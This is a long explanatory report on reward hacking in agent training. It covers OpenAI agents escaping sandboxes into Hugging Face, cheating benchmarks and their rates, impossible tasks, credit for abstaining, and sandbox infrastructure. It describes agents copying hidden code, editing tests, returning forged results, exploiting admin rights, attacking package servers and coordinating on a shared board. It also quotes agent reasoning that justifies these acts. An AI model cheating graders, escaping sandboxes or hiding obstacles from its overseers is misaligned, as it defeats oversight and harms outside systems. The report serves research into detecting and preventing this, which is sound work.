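In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. While investigating the incident, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found earlier cheating that had earned rewards.

In one training task, the agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original code. It could send inputs to the original and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent discovered that a flaw in the setup let it write files into the environment where the original was stored. It used this flaw to get the code, which it copied exactly into its submission. The submission earned a positive reward, and the training update reinforced the behaviour.

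If a grader only compares outputs, no submission can score higher than an exact copy of the expected output. The reward reinforces both the copying and the steps that led to it, including the search for a flaw in the setup, which is a skill the agent can use against almost any environment.

OpenAI searched the models' chains of thought from past training runs and reports that these forms of cheating increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. It gives no rate for the increase, but it does plot a related behaviour, probing infrastructure outside the task, which also increased during part of one run.

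This is a company's account of its own training, but it is unflattering, so the direction of the trend is probably right. The cause is less certain. Reinforcement would produce such a rise, but models also get better at finding exploits as they become more capable during training. The search also depends on models writing about what they are doing. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. The library case got through because nobody noticed it at the time, and an unnoticed exploit can keep earning rewards.

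### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

To compare models, researchers need to give them the same opportunities to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on realistic tasks that they could complete either honestly or by cheating. The tasks fall into four families: processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps. Thaman ran the steps separately and in chains of up to seven, where later steps need the files from earlier ones.

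The agents had a command line, Python and 15 minutes, but no internet access. Their instructions were to complete the task, with no mention of cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the correct results, and a separate program searched the log of each run for exploits. A run could therefore count as both correct and exploitative.

In one log task, the honest solution is to filter a 50-megabyte file, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two. It listed the folder, found the grader's index file, and copied the answers from it. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

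The table gives the share of runs with an exploit. The hard versions have more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
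| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Every model cheated more on the hard tasks, where a successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the other tasks. Cheating rates also jumped in chains of five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. Both results fit Thaman's explanation that agents cheat when the exploit is much easier than the honest solution.

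When checked by hand, 47 of 50 runs flagged by the detection program were real exploits, and 50 unflagged runs contained none. The smallest exploit rates still deserve little weight. Thaman describes ten instances of each family per model, or 60 scored steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. The reported rate for DeepSeek-V3 on the data tasks is 0.4%, which must reflect more runs or some averaging. The models are also one or two generations old now.

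Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit in four ways. Each reduced the average exploit rate from a baseline of 6.5%:

- Moving the grader out of reach and making it reject malformed output: 3.8%.
- Removing files that the task did not require: 4.1%.
- Verifying each step: 4.4%.
- Randomising file names and other intermediate outputs: 5.2%.

All four together brought the rate down to 0.8%. The share of tasks that agents completed correctly hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The 6.5% baseline is higher than the average of the standard rates in the table, about 4.6%, so the two figures can't cover the same set of runs.)

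Most of these measures are ordinary software engineering, so the result is encouraging for anyone who builds environments. But they remove opportunities to cheat without changing the model. An agent that copied answers from an index file would presumably do so again in the next sandbox that contained one.

### Reinforcement learning as a cause

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on good examples and R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9% and V3's was 0.6%, and the gap was at least 11.7 percentage points in every task family.

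Neither chance nor pretraining can explain a difference that large. But all of the two models' training after pretraining differed. R1-Zero received a great deal of reinforcement learning and also skipped the usual fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. The missing fine-tuning may account for some of the gap. Thaman therefore calls the result strong evidence of an association with training dominated by reinforcement learning, and does not claim to have isolated the cause.

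The benchmark's other comparisons are weaker. OpenAI's rates rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, but o3 is also more capable. Among Anthropic's models, Thaman compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) with the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0%) and classes the older model as more reliant on reinforcement learning. That classification is questionable, since Liu and Hu reason that the models behind Anthropic's coding agent must have gone through extensive reinforcement learning. If so, the zero rates of the 4.5 models suggest that a developer can use reinforcement learning extensively and still produce a model that rarely cheats on tasks like these.

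Experiments that change only the grader, such as those by Helff and colleagues using puzzles about trains, are better evidence. They show that training against a grader that rewards cheating causes cheating, at least in small models. The evidence that reinforcement learning in general causes cheating is much weaker.

### Rates in developers' system cards

Developers report that new models hack less often than their predecessors. In January 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees also had the impression that models had become better at not hacking over the past year, although robustness to hacking remained the top priority for environments.

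Anthropic (2025) evaluated reward hacking in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and later corrected its figures for impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the company trained GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits on tasks too large or too vague, with imperfect results. For 2026, a third-party summary titled *Reward Hacking* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, and The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* gives OpenAI's result from a test based on the Hugging Face incident.

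| Developer's test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
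| Exceeding its authority in a hacking test | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The two companies' figures can't be compared, because Anthropic's tasks have no honest solution, which pushes the rates up, while OpenAI's test measures whether an agent exceeds its permissions. The zero also calls for caution. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

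According to passages from the latest card, from November 2026, that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A low rate of cheating is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being watched.

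Outside testers give several models the same tasks, which makes comparisons easier, but their results vary enormously:

- The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that all five models it tested cheated on hacking exercises, at rates from 7.8% (Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). As The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports, the institute saw no clear link with capability and thought that training methods mattered a great deal.
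- The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, which the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal covered in September, leaves a file with the answer where the agent can find it. OpenAI's Astra had the lowest rate, at 48.2%, and Grok 4.6 had the highest, at 81.5%.
- The AI security company Gray Swan published rates on 1 December for 25 scenarios. According to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

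The gap between Astra's 48.2% and its successor's 0.8% is probably mostly due to differences between the tests. Even within CheatBench, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of the games and on 100% of the tasks that involved difficult reports or knowledge questions. A single hacking rate for a model therefore means very little without a description of the test.

Some evidence also suggests that the decline has not been steady. Cursor found that reward hacking was far more common with newer models than with older ones, though OpenAI's models did not show the same increase. Cursor measured the use of known fixes on public benchmarks, which differs from cheating on an impossible task. A developer could reduce cheating on impossible tasks and still see its models use known fixes more often as they get better at searching.

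### When a shortcut counts as cheating

Liu and Hu quote Anthropic's definition of reward hacking, which covers a model that manages to "technically satisfy the rules while violating the original intent of a task". Applying this definition requires knowing what the task was meant to achieve.

Cheating can be hard to distinguish from creative problem solving, as in a simulated customer-service test of Claude Opus 4.5. An airline's policy did not allow a customer's booking to be changed, but the model found an indirect way to change it that the wording permitted. The grader marked this as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic praised the answer as creative problem solving but acknowledged that such behaviour could count as reward hacking in other contexts. When Anthropic changed the policy to explicitly rule out every way of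 changing the booking, the model stopped using the loophole.

This agent would please the customer but not the airline. In training, whoever writes the grader determines whether such behavior is rewarded, often without having thought of the case. A grader that checked whether the agent had followed the expected policy would discourage the loophole, while one that checked whether the customer got the new flight would encourage it.

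Whether a shortcut counts as cheating also depends on the purpose of the task. A programmer who finds that the date library's maintainers have already fixed the leap-year bug should normally just use their fix. An agent that does this in training gets a reward for looking up a fix, when the developer wanted it to practise repairing code. OpenAI similarly says that people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, and that this makes the boundary "difficult to draw during training".

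In some of these cases, clear rules show whether the agent cheated. CheatBench did not expressly forbid agents to open the answer file, so some may have had reason to think it was allowed. The exercises at the AI Security Institute did have clear rules, but The Decoder reports that the models, when questioned afterwards, described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time and often said it was permitted. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, typically by saying that the shortcut was more efficient.

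A misunderstanding can't explain every case. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus failed seven times to design a protein, then found another agent's finished calculations. According to 24 Kanal, it wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and opened the file a second later. The library task had ruled out access to the original from the start, but the agent exploited a security flaw to reach it.

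## Tasks that cannot be solved

The agent that copied the hidden library could in principle have rebuilt it honestly, but no permitted course of action can complete an unsolvable task. Most unsolvable tasks in training are there by mistake. They make bad training material because even a very good agent can't earn the reward through honest work, so any attempt that does earn it got it some other way.

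### How tasks break

A task is often impossible because the sandbox lacks something it depends on. On 8 May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had to complete a spreadsheet using material from several Google Drive links, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI says it did not intend to create an impossible task. Four days later, a task in another run required a protein database file that the agent could not access.

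Sometimes the tools lack a function that the instruction requires. Another OpenAI training task told the agent to publish a post on a social media site inside the sandbox with a timestamp of noon on 22 April 2025, but the interface had no way to set the time.

The instruction and the grader can also contradict each other. If the bug report for the date library specifies 29 days but the hidden test requires 30 because of a typo, every correct fix fails.

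Some tasks are impossible for reasons their writers didn't know. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of hacking skill, gives the agent a program with a known vulnerability and requires a working attack that uses it. Not every vulnerability allows such an attack, and it can take an expert a long time to determine whether one does.

A task that used to work can also fail because a server is down. OpenAI says that, at the scale of its training runs, unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every problem has its intended solution.

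Few figures exist on how common impossible tasks are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production training mix during a month-long review in spring 2026. That figure includes environments that were solvable but easy to cheat, so the share of impossible ones must be lower. In the inspections of *Agent World Model*, a little over a tenth of the tasks were blocked.

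### What training rewards on a broken task

If every attempt at an unsolvable task fails, the developer only wastes some compute. Training becomes harmful once an attempt passes by cheating, because GRPO reinforces a lone success very strongly and the group contains no legitimate successes to weaken that effect.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at tasks that all look equally hard, and 100 of them are at broken tasks. On the solvable tasks, honest work passes 3% of the time, which gives 27 passes. On the broken tasks, the agent always tries to cheat and succeeds 5% of the time, which gives 5 passes. Broken tasks are then 10% of the attempts but about 16% of the rewarded ones, and those 5 rewards all reinforce cheating.

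Dropping every task that the model never passes makes the training mixture worse in one respect, because a larger share of the remaining tasks can be passed only by cheating. The filter removes the broken tasks that can't be cheated, which only wasted compute, and leaves the ones with a working exploit. A broken task that the model passes 5% of the time looks like a hard task that can be solved.

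OpenAI's training cases show both outcomes. The agent with the spreadsheet reasoned for a long time, then tried to reach the internet by attacking the server that supplied its software packages. The attack failed, and OpenAI doesn't report any reward. The agent with the social media post searched its environment and found that its browser ran with administrator rights. It used them to change the time behind the interface and earned a positive reward.

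OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings in this way especially often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. Broken tasks may therefore account for part of the rise in probing during training.

### The unsolved tasks in ExploitGym

Agents behaved similarly in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. They broke into Hugging Face, and they had found a way to leave each other messages on what was effectively a shared board. Because this was a test rather than training, it is evidence of habits the models already had.

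The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved across many attempts. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this set, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The benchmark's creators say that a fraction of the tasks may be impossible, but some of the 198 unsolved ones are probably just very hard. The figure therefore doesn't show whether agents turned to the board because their task was broken or because it was difficult. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and one from Redwood Research, provides some independent evidence. They found that the agents that first went looking for a way to cheat were usually ones with an impossible task. One agent acknowledged in its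 chain of thought that an attack on outside systems exceeded its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts but had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, the setting that determines how much an agent may think. OpenAI had given some agents far more reasoning effort than its public products allow. Part of the increase must come from agents that work longer having more time to stumble on the board. But OpenAI also says that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and that they turned to less permissible methods as they went on.

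METR found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the hacking, and none in which it did so. One reason the agents gave was that they had no obvious way to reach a person.

### Impossible tasks made on purpose

Researchers can measure this tendency by deliberately breaking tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the instruction. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value, such as 30 days in February 2024 for the date library. In the "conflicting" version, a second test contradicts the first, so that the same function has to return both 29 and 28.

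For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran each altered test suite against the original fix and against unchanged code, and discarded the suite if either passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on what had failed. Their instructions told them not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if they found a flaw. Any pass therefore meant the agent had broken the specification.

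GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short programming problems from the other benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Zhong and colleagues sorted the methods into four types:

- editing the tests
- recognising the test's input and returning the value it expects
- counting calls, so that the same function gives a different answer the second time
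- redefining "equals", so that a comparison with any value succeeds

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods. Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, perhaps because even cheating takes some understanding of the code. Thaman found that agents cheated more on hard tasks than on easy ones when the tasks could be solved honestly.

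On the short problems, GPT-5's cheating rate depended heavily on the prompt. It cheated on 92% of the conflicting versions when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but on only 1% when a stricter prompt told it to stop if it found a flaw. The 92% figure somewhat overstates its tendency to cheat, since the looser prompt did ask it to pass the tests. In the larger repositories, the strict prompt helped much less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

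Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it did not stop the other three methods of cheating.

The most useful result for training is that some agents cheat much less when they can stop and report the problem. In the standard setup, an agent that had noticed the contradiction still had to keep taking turns and reading about its failures. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run immediately. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed little. Much of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore happened because the run gave them no alternative.

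These models are more than a year old. Anthropic's newer figures for its own impossible coding tasks suggest that hacking has become less common, though Claude Mythos Preview still hacked more than a third of the tasks. Those rates can't be compared with ImpossibleBench's, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an earlier Anthropic system card didn't disclose how the company built or scored such tasks.

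### Credit for reporting that a task is impossible

ImpossibleBench let agents stop and report a problem but did not reward them for doing so. In training, an agent that does this usually scores 0, the same as one that fails. A simplified model shows why the obvious remedy, giving partial credit for such reports, is harder than it sounds.

Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a report that the task is impossible earns *a*. Cheating passes a broken task with probability *c*, and honest work passes a hard but solvable task with probability *s*.

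- On the broken task, cheating earns c on average and reporting earns a. To deter cheating, a has to be greater than c.
- On the solvable task, honest work earns s on average and reporting earns a. To avoid paying the agent to surrender, a has to be less than s.

If c is 1% and s is 10%, any credit between those values works. If c is 5% and s is 3%, no credit works. A credit of 4%, for example, is too small to deter cheating but large enough that the agent earns more reward on average by giving up than by trying to solve the task. The second case is realistic for the hard tasks that developers most want to train on, and c will tend to grow as agents get better at hacking.

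The conflict disappears if the grader can identify the broken tasks, because it can then credit reports on those tasks only. Even so, a high credit a is risky if the agent can't tell which tasks are broken. If 10% of the tasks are broken, an agent that reports every task earns an average of 0.1 × a. An agent that works on every task, cheating on the broken ones, earns 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.032. Reporting every task therefore earns more if the credit is above 0.32.

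In this model, the agent chooses between working and reporting at the start. A real agent can work first and report later. If it can tell whether its solution is right, it will submit the solutions that work and report the rest, which earns s + (1 − s)a. That is always more than a, so the credit doesn't stop it from trying. The credit doesn't stop cheating either, because an agent that can tell whether its exploit worked will try the exploit first and report the task only if the exploit fails. The credit deters such an agent only if the developer detects the attempt and withholds the credit.

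In GRPO, if one attempt in a group of eight reports the task and the other seven fail, the report gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the credit is 0.9 or 0.02, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the credit. When the honest pass rate is 3%, 78% of groups of eight contain no pass. GRPO can therefore push a model towards giving up even when the credit is below s.

### Experiments with credit for stopping

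Most experiments on this question use models that answer questions, not agents. They confirm that the ordinary reward discourages stopping. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that when a wrong answer and no answer both score 0, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Even when frontier models were told that they could abstain and that errors carried severe penalties, they typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong.

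In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with different rewards for "I don't know". They scored wrong answers −1, but the table rescales their rewards so that a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one 1. This doesn't change which choice earns more reward.

| Credit for "I don't know" | Granite 2B: correct | Granite 2B: "I don't know" | Qwen 4B: correct | Qwen 4B: "I don't know" |
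|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| 0.375 | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. Granite answered far fewer questions once the credit exceeded its success rate, as the condition a < s predicts. Qwen, whose success rate was slightly above the highest credit, kept answering more than half of the questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be noise.

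Giving credit for abstaining can also have no effect if the model almost never abstains. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite wrote "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers before training, so there was almost nothing to reinforce, and after training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain by imitation before reinforcement learning. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%. Reinforcement learning without the imitation step had raised right answers to 66%. An agent that has never reported a broken task would probably also need to learn to do so by imitation first.

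*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why it is hard to train a model to give up only some of the time. In one experiment, a small network had 50 steps to find its way through a maze, or could retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. Every maze was solvable. When the network was trained with RLOO and a credit of 0.1 for retreating, it stopped retreating. At 0.2, it kept some ability to solve mazes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 upwards, it soon retreated every time.

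Once that happens, training can't easily undo it. A network that retreats in 99.9% of attempts rarely produces a success to learn from, and the update shrinks in proportion to the share of attempts in which it does anything else. The network might have become good enough at mazes to make trying worthwhile, but it gets too little practice.

Setting the credit below the current success rate, and adjusting it as that rate changes, worked better. Arora and colleagues did better still by changing what the training maximises. With credit a, their method maximises

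(1 − a) × log P(success) + a × log P(success or fallback)

for each task, where a fallback is any safe way of stopping. Because a logarithm falls steeply near zero, the method puts great weight on successes when they are rare. If a group of 64 attempts has 1 success and 32 fallbacks and a is 0.4, the success counts about 50 times as much as each fallback. Under the plain reward it would count 2.5 times as much.

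The method also worked on language models. On AIME competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when prompted to always attempt an answer and 8.9% of the time when prompted to be careful. Its rate of correct answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the careful prompt, so most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong.

Of these experiments, the one closest to an agent's work is a game of Minesweeper, in which a model uncovers squares one turn at a time and loses if it hits a mine. A model trained without credit for stopping safely won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. A model trained with the new method and a credit of 0.5 won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained with RLOO and the same credit learned never to finish a game. The model trained without credit made most of its errors in the second half of the game, when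 a win was becoming unlikely and it lost nothing by gambling.

None of these tasks had a way to cheat, and Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks. Their formula gives extra weight to rare successes, which helps on hard but solvable tasks. On broken tasks this could backfire, because a successful cheat counts as a success. With a credit of 0.4 for reporting and cheating that works 5% of the time, the formula reaches its maximum when the agent tries to cheat in (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.05), or 63%, of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually eliminate the cheating, because reporting earns eight times as much on average.

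### When the grader knows which tasks are broken

Other researchers avoid the conflict by training on questions they know are unanswerable. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) gives the full reward of 1 for abstaining on questions labelled as under-specified. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also check whether the model correctly names the missing information. Their 3-billion-parameter model got better at declining unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones.

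Checking the stated obstacle would suit agent tasks well. A developer could take a working task, delete a file it needs, and give full credit only to a report that names the file. An agent that writes "this task is impossible" whenever the work gets hard would earn no credit. This check covers only tasks the developer broke on purpose. Developers would hope the habit carries over to tasks broken by accident, but there is no direct evidence yet that it does for agents with a command line.

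Such training could also save compute. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models reason for longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, whereas people in a small comparison study did not. The researchers rewarded models for working out efficiently whether a question contained enough information. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the chains of thought became 44% shorter.

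### Confirming that a task has a solution

Keeping broken tasks out is simpler. Anthropic now tells organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task can't be completed. This advice is about tests, but the case for it is stronger in training, where cheating can earn a reward. The company says that environments where agents can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in its models.

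A reference solution must run under the same conditions as the agent to prove that a task can be solved. A person with a browser may well have been able to solve the spreadsheet task. A developer who replays the solution in the actual sandbox, with the agent's tools and network restrictions, would catch the dead links, the missing file and the post whose time can't be set. Repeating the replay during training would catch servers that have since gone down. Replaying solutions takes little work for mined coding tasks, which come with a fix.

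Confirming that a task can be solved is much harder for tasks like those in ExploitGym, where nobody may know whether a solution exists. A developer can pay an expert to look for one, or leave out every task that no person or model has solved. Leaving them out is safer, but it removes some of the most valuable tasks for a frontier model. For training, that loss seems worth accepting unless the sandbox and grader are very hard to cheat, because a developer can't tell from the score whether the first model to pass such a task solved it or cheated.

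### What persistence is worth

Developers have good reasons to want agents that don't give up. OpenAI calls the ability to work persistently for long periods crucial for complex tasks. Training also depends on persistence. If an agent passes a task without cheating in 3% of attempts, a group of 64 attempts has an 86% chance of containing at least one such pass. If the agent gave up immediately in half of them, the chance would fall to 62%, and the model would learn from fewer of the hard tasks.

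The persistence that helps an agent solve hard tasks is useless on a broken one, and it gives the agent more time to find an exploit. The harm depends on what the agent does in that time, since rereading a spreadsheet for an hour wastes compute, while attacking a package server can compromise other systems. Training agents to give up sooner would reduce both problems, but they would also abandon some hard tasks they could have solved. It makes more sense to penalise agents for going outside the permitted tools, however long they have been working, and to let them stop without penalty when they can get no further with those tools.

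Stopping to report a problem is also more useful in ordinary use than in training. A person who asked for the spreadsheet could have fixed the links within minutes of hearing that they didn't open. In a training run, nobody is there to fix them, and a grader that checks only the finished spreadsheet gives the agent's accurate report a 0.

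## Running thousands of sandboxes: speed, faults and isolation

A large training run has thousands of attempts under way at once, too many for people to watch, so programs start, score and delete them. Faults in those programs affect the rewards. The programs also have to keep the agents inside their sandboxes, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents got out several times, in tests and in training.

### The machinery

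A training system has four main parts:

- The scheduler starts a sandbox for each attempt, loads the task's starting state and deletes the sandbox afterwards.
- The model servers hold a copy of the weights on graphics processors (GPUs). Each time a sandbox returns some output, they write the agent's next command.
- The graders score the finished attempts. A test suite can run on an ordinary processor, but a language model acting as judge needs GPUs too.
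- The trainer calculates new weights from the scored attempts and sends them to the model servers.

Starting a sandbox can be slow because the machine may first have to fetch a large container image. Alibaba's Qwen team built 807,693 coding environments, which at one gigabyte each would fill about 800 terabytes, too much to keep on every machine. The scheduler in Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* starts and recycles sandboxes in the background so training doesn't have to wait for them. Every coding sandbox offers the same basic tools for searching, reading and editing files and running commands, whatever software the project needs.

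Meituan runs thousands of these coding sandboxes in parallel, and its training system supports up to 32,000 environments at once. The company trained on just over 10,000 environments, so the 32,000 are presumably running copies, including several attempts at the same task. The model has 560 billion parameters but uses only about 27 billion of them for each token, so each attempt takes much less computation than the model's size suggests.

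In 2025, OpenAI trained agents across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. A member of the team guessed that computing power had grown about 100,000 times since the company's 2017 experiments with browser tasks. These figures describe capacity, so they don't show how many attempts a system finishes per hour or how much of the time its GPUs are idle.

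### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In the simplest design, the servers run a batch of attempts, the trainer updates the weights once all of them have finished, and the servers use the new weights for the next batch. This *synchronous* training works well when every attempt takes about the same time, but agents' attempts vary widely in length. One agent may submit a fix after five commands while another is still running tests two hours later.

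Suppose a batch has 100 attempts, of which 90 take 10 minutes, 9 take 30 minutes and 1 takes 120 minutes. Together they need 1,290 minutes of work. If all 100 run at once and their slots stay reserved until the last one finishes, the batch ties up 100 × 120 = 12,000 minutes of server capacity. About 89% of that capacity goes unused, and the trainer is idle for the full two hours.

Attempts also have to wait for tools. While a sandbox runs a three-minute test suite, for example, the model generates no text for that attempt. If attempts spend three-quarters of their time waiting for tools, the system needs about four sandboxes for every attempt the servers can generate text for at once to keep the servers busy, which is one reason for running so many.

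*Asynchronous* training removes most of the waiting. As soon as one attempt ends, the scheduler starts another, and the trainer updates the weights whenever enough scored attempts have arrived. In the example, the same servers could finish about 930 attempts in two hours instead of 100. The real gain would be smaller, because GPUs generate each attempt somewhat faster when they handle fewer at once. Meituan built its asynchronous system, DORA, for attempts of very uneven length, and names this kind of infrastructure as a requirement for training agents at scale.

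### Learning from older attempts

If the trainer produces new weights every 10 minutes, a two-hour attempt finishes 12 versions after it began. The system can switch an unfinished attempt to the new weights, so that different versions of the model write its beginning and its end. Or it can keep the old version running until its attempts are done. Meituan calls DORA a "multi-version" system, which suggests the second approach.

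Either way, the trainer learns from attempts that the current model might not make. The policy gradient formula assumes that the model being updated wrote the attempts, so the trainer has to correct for the difference. It does this by multiplying each attempt's contribution by

P(attempt | current weights) / P(attempt | weights that wrote it)

Suppose the agent on the date library started by reproducing the error in 20% of attempts when the batch began, and now does so in 40%. Each attempt in the old batch that started this way should count double, because 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. Each of the others should count for 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. With these weights, the old batch has the same proportions as a new one. The correction requires the probability each token had when the agent wrote it, so systems such as LEGO-RL record it for every token.

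The correction becomes unreliable for long attempts. If each of 10,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the whole attempt has become about 22,000 times more likely (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) and would outweigh everything else in the batch. GRPO and PPO therefore correct each token separately and clip the result. This keeps the update stable but makes it approximate. Clipping also wastes some old data, because it tends to leave out more tokens the older an attempt is.

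Asynchronous training can also change which tasks the model learns from. Short attempts arrive first, so the first batches contain too many easy tasks and quick failures. Discarding attempts that began too many model versions ago would mostly remove the long ones, and developers often build asynchronous systems in order to train on long tasks.

### Faults that look like failures

A time limit stops attempts that are stuck, but it also stops a correct fix whose tests run slowly because other sandboxes are overloading the machine. If all eight attempts in a group are correct, GRPO makes no change to the model. If one of them times out and is scored as a failure, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The model then learns to avoid whatever it happened to do in the slow attempt.

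Small fault rates add up over long tasks. If one tool call in 1,000 fails for reasons unrelated to the agent, 26% of attempts with 300 calls will include at least one such failure. Many agents will retry the command, but some will conclude that the tool doesn't work, and others will run out of time.

If a service that a group of attempts depends on crashes and stays down throughout, all the honest attempts fail. If it comes back halfway through, later attempts may pass where earlier ones failed, so training rewards the agent for starting late. An outage can also prompt the same kind of probing as a broken task. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that a research model looked for other routes to the internet after a network service in its sandbox failed.

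The obvious remedy is to leave such attempts out of the update, as SWE-Master did when a container failed to start. This is safe for faults that occur before the agent has done anything. Later on, the agent itself may have caused the crash, for example by filling the disk. In July 2026, sustained activity by agents brought down the service that supplied software packages to OpenAI's sandboxes. If a training system excludes every crashed attempt, an agent that is about to fail can avoid the penalty by crashing the sandbox.

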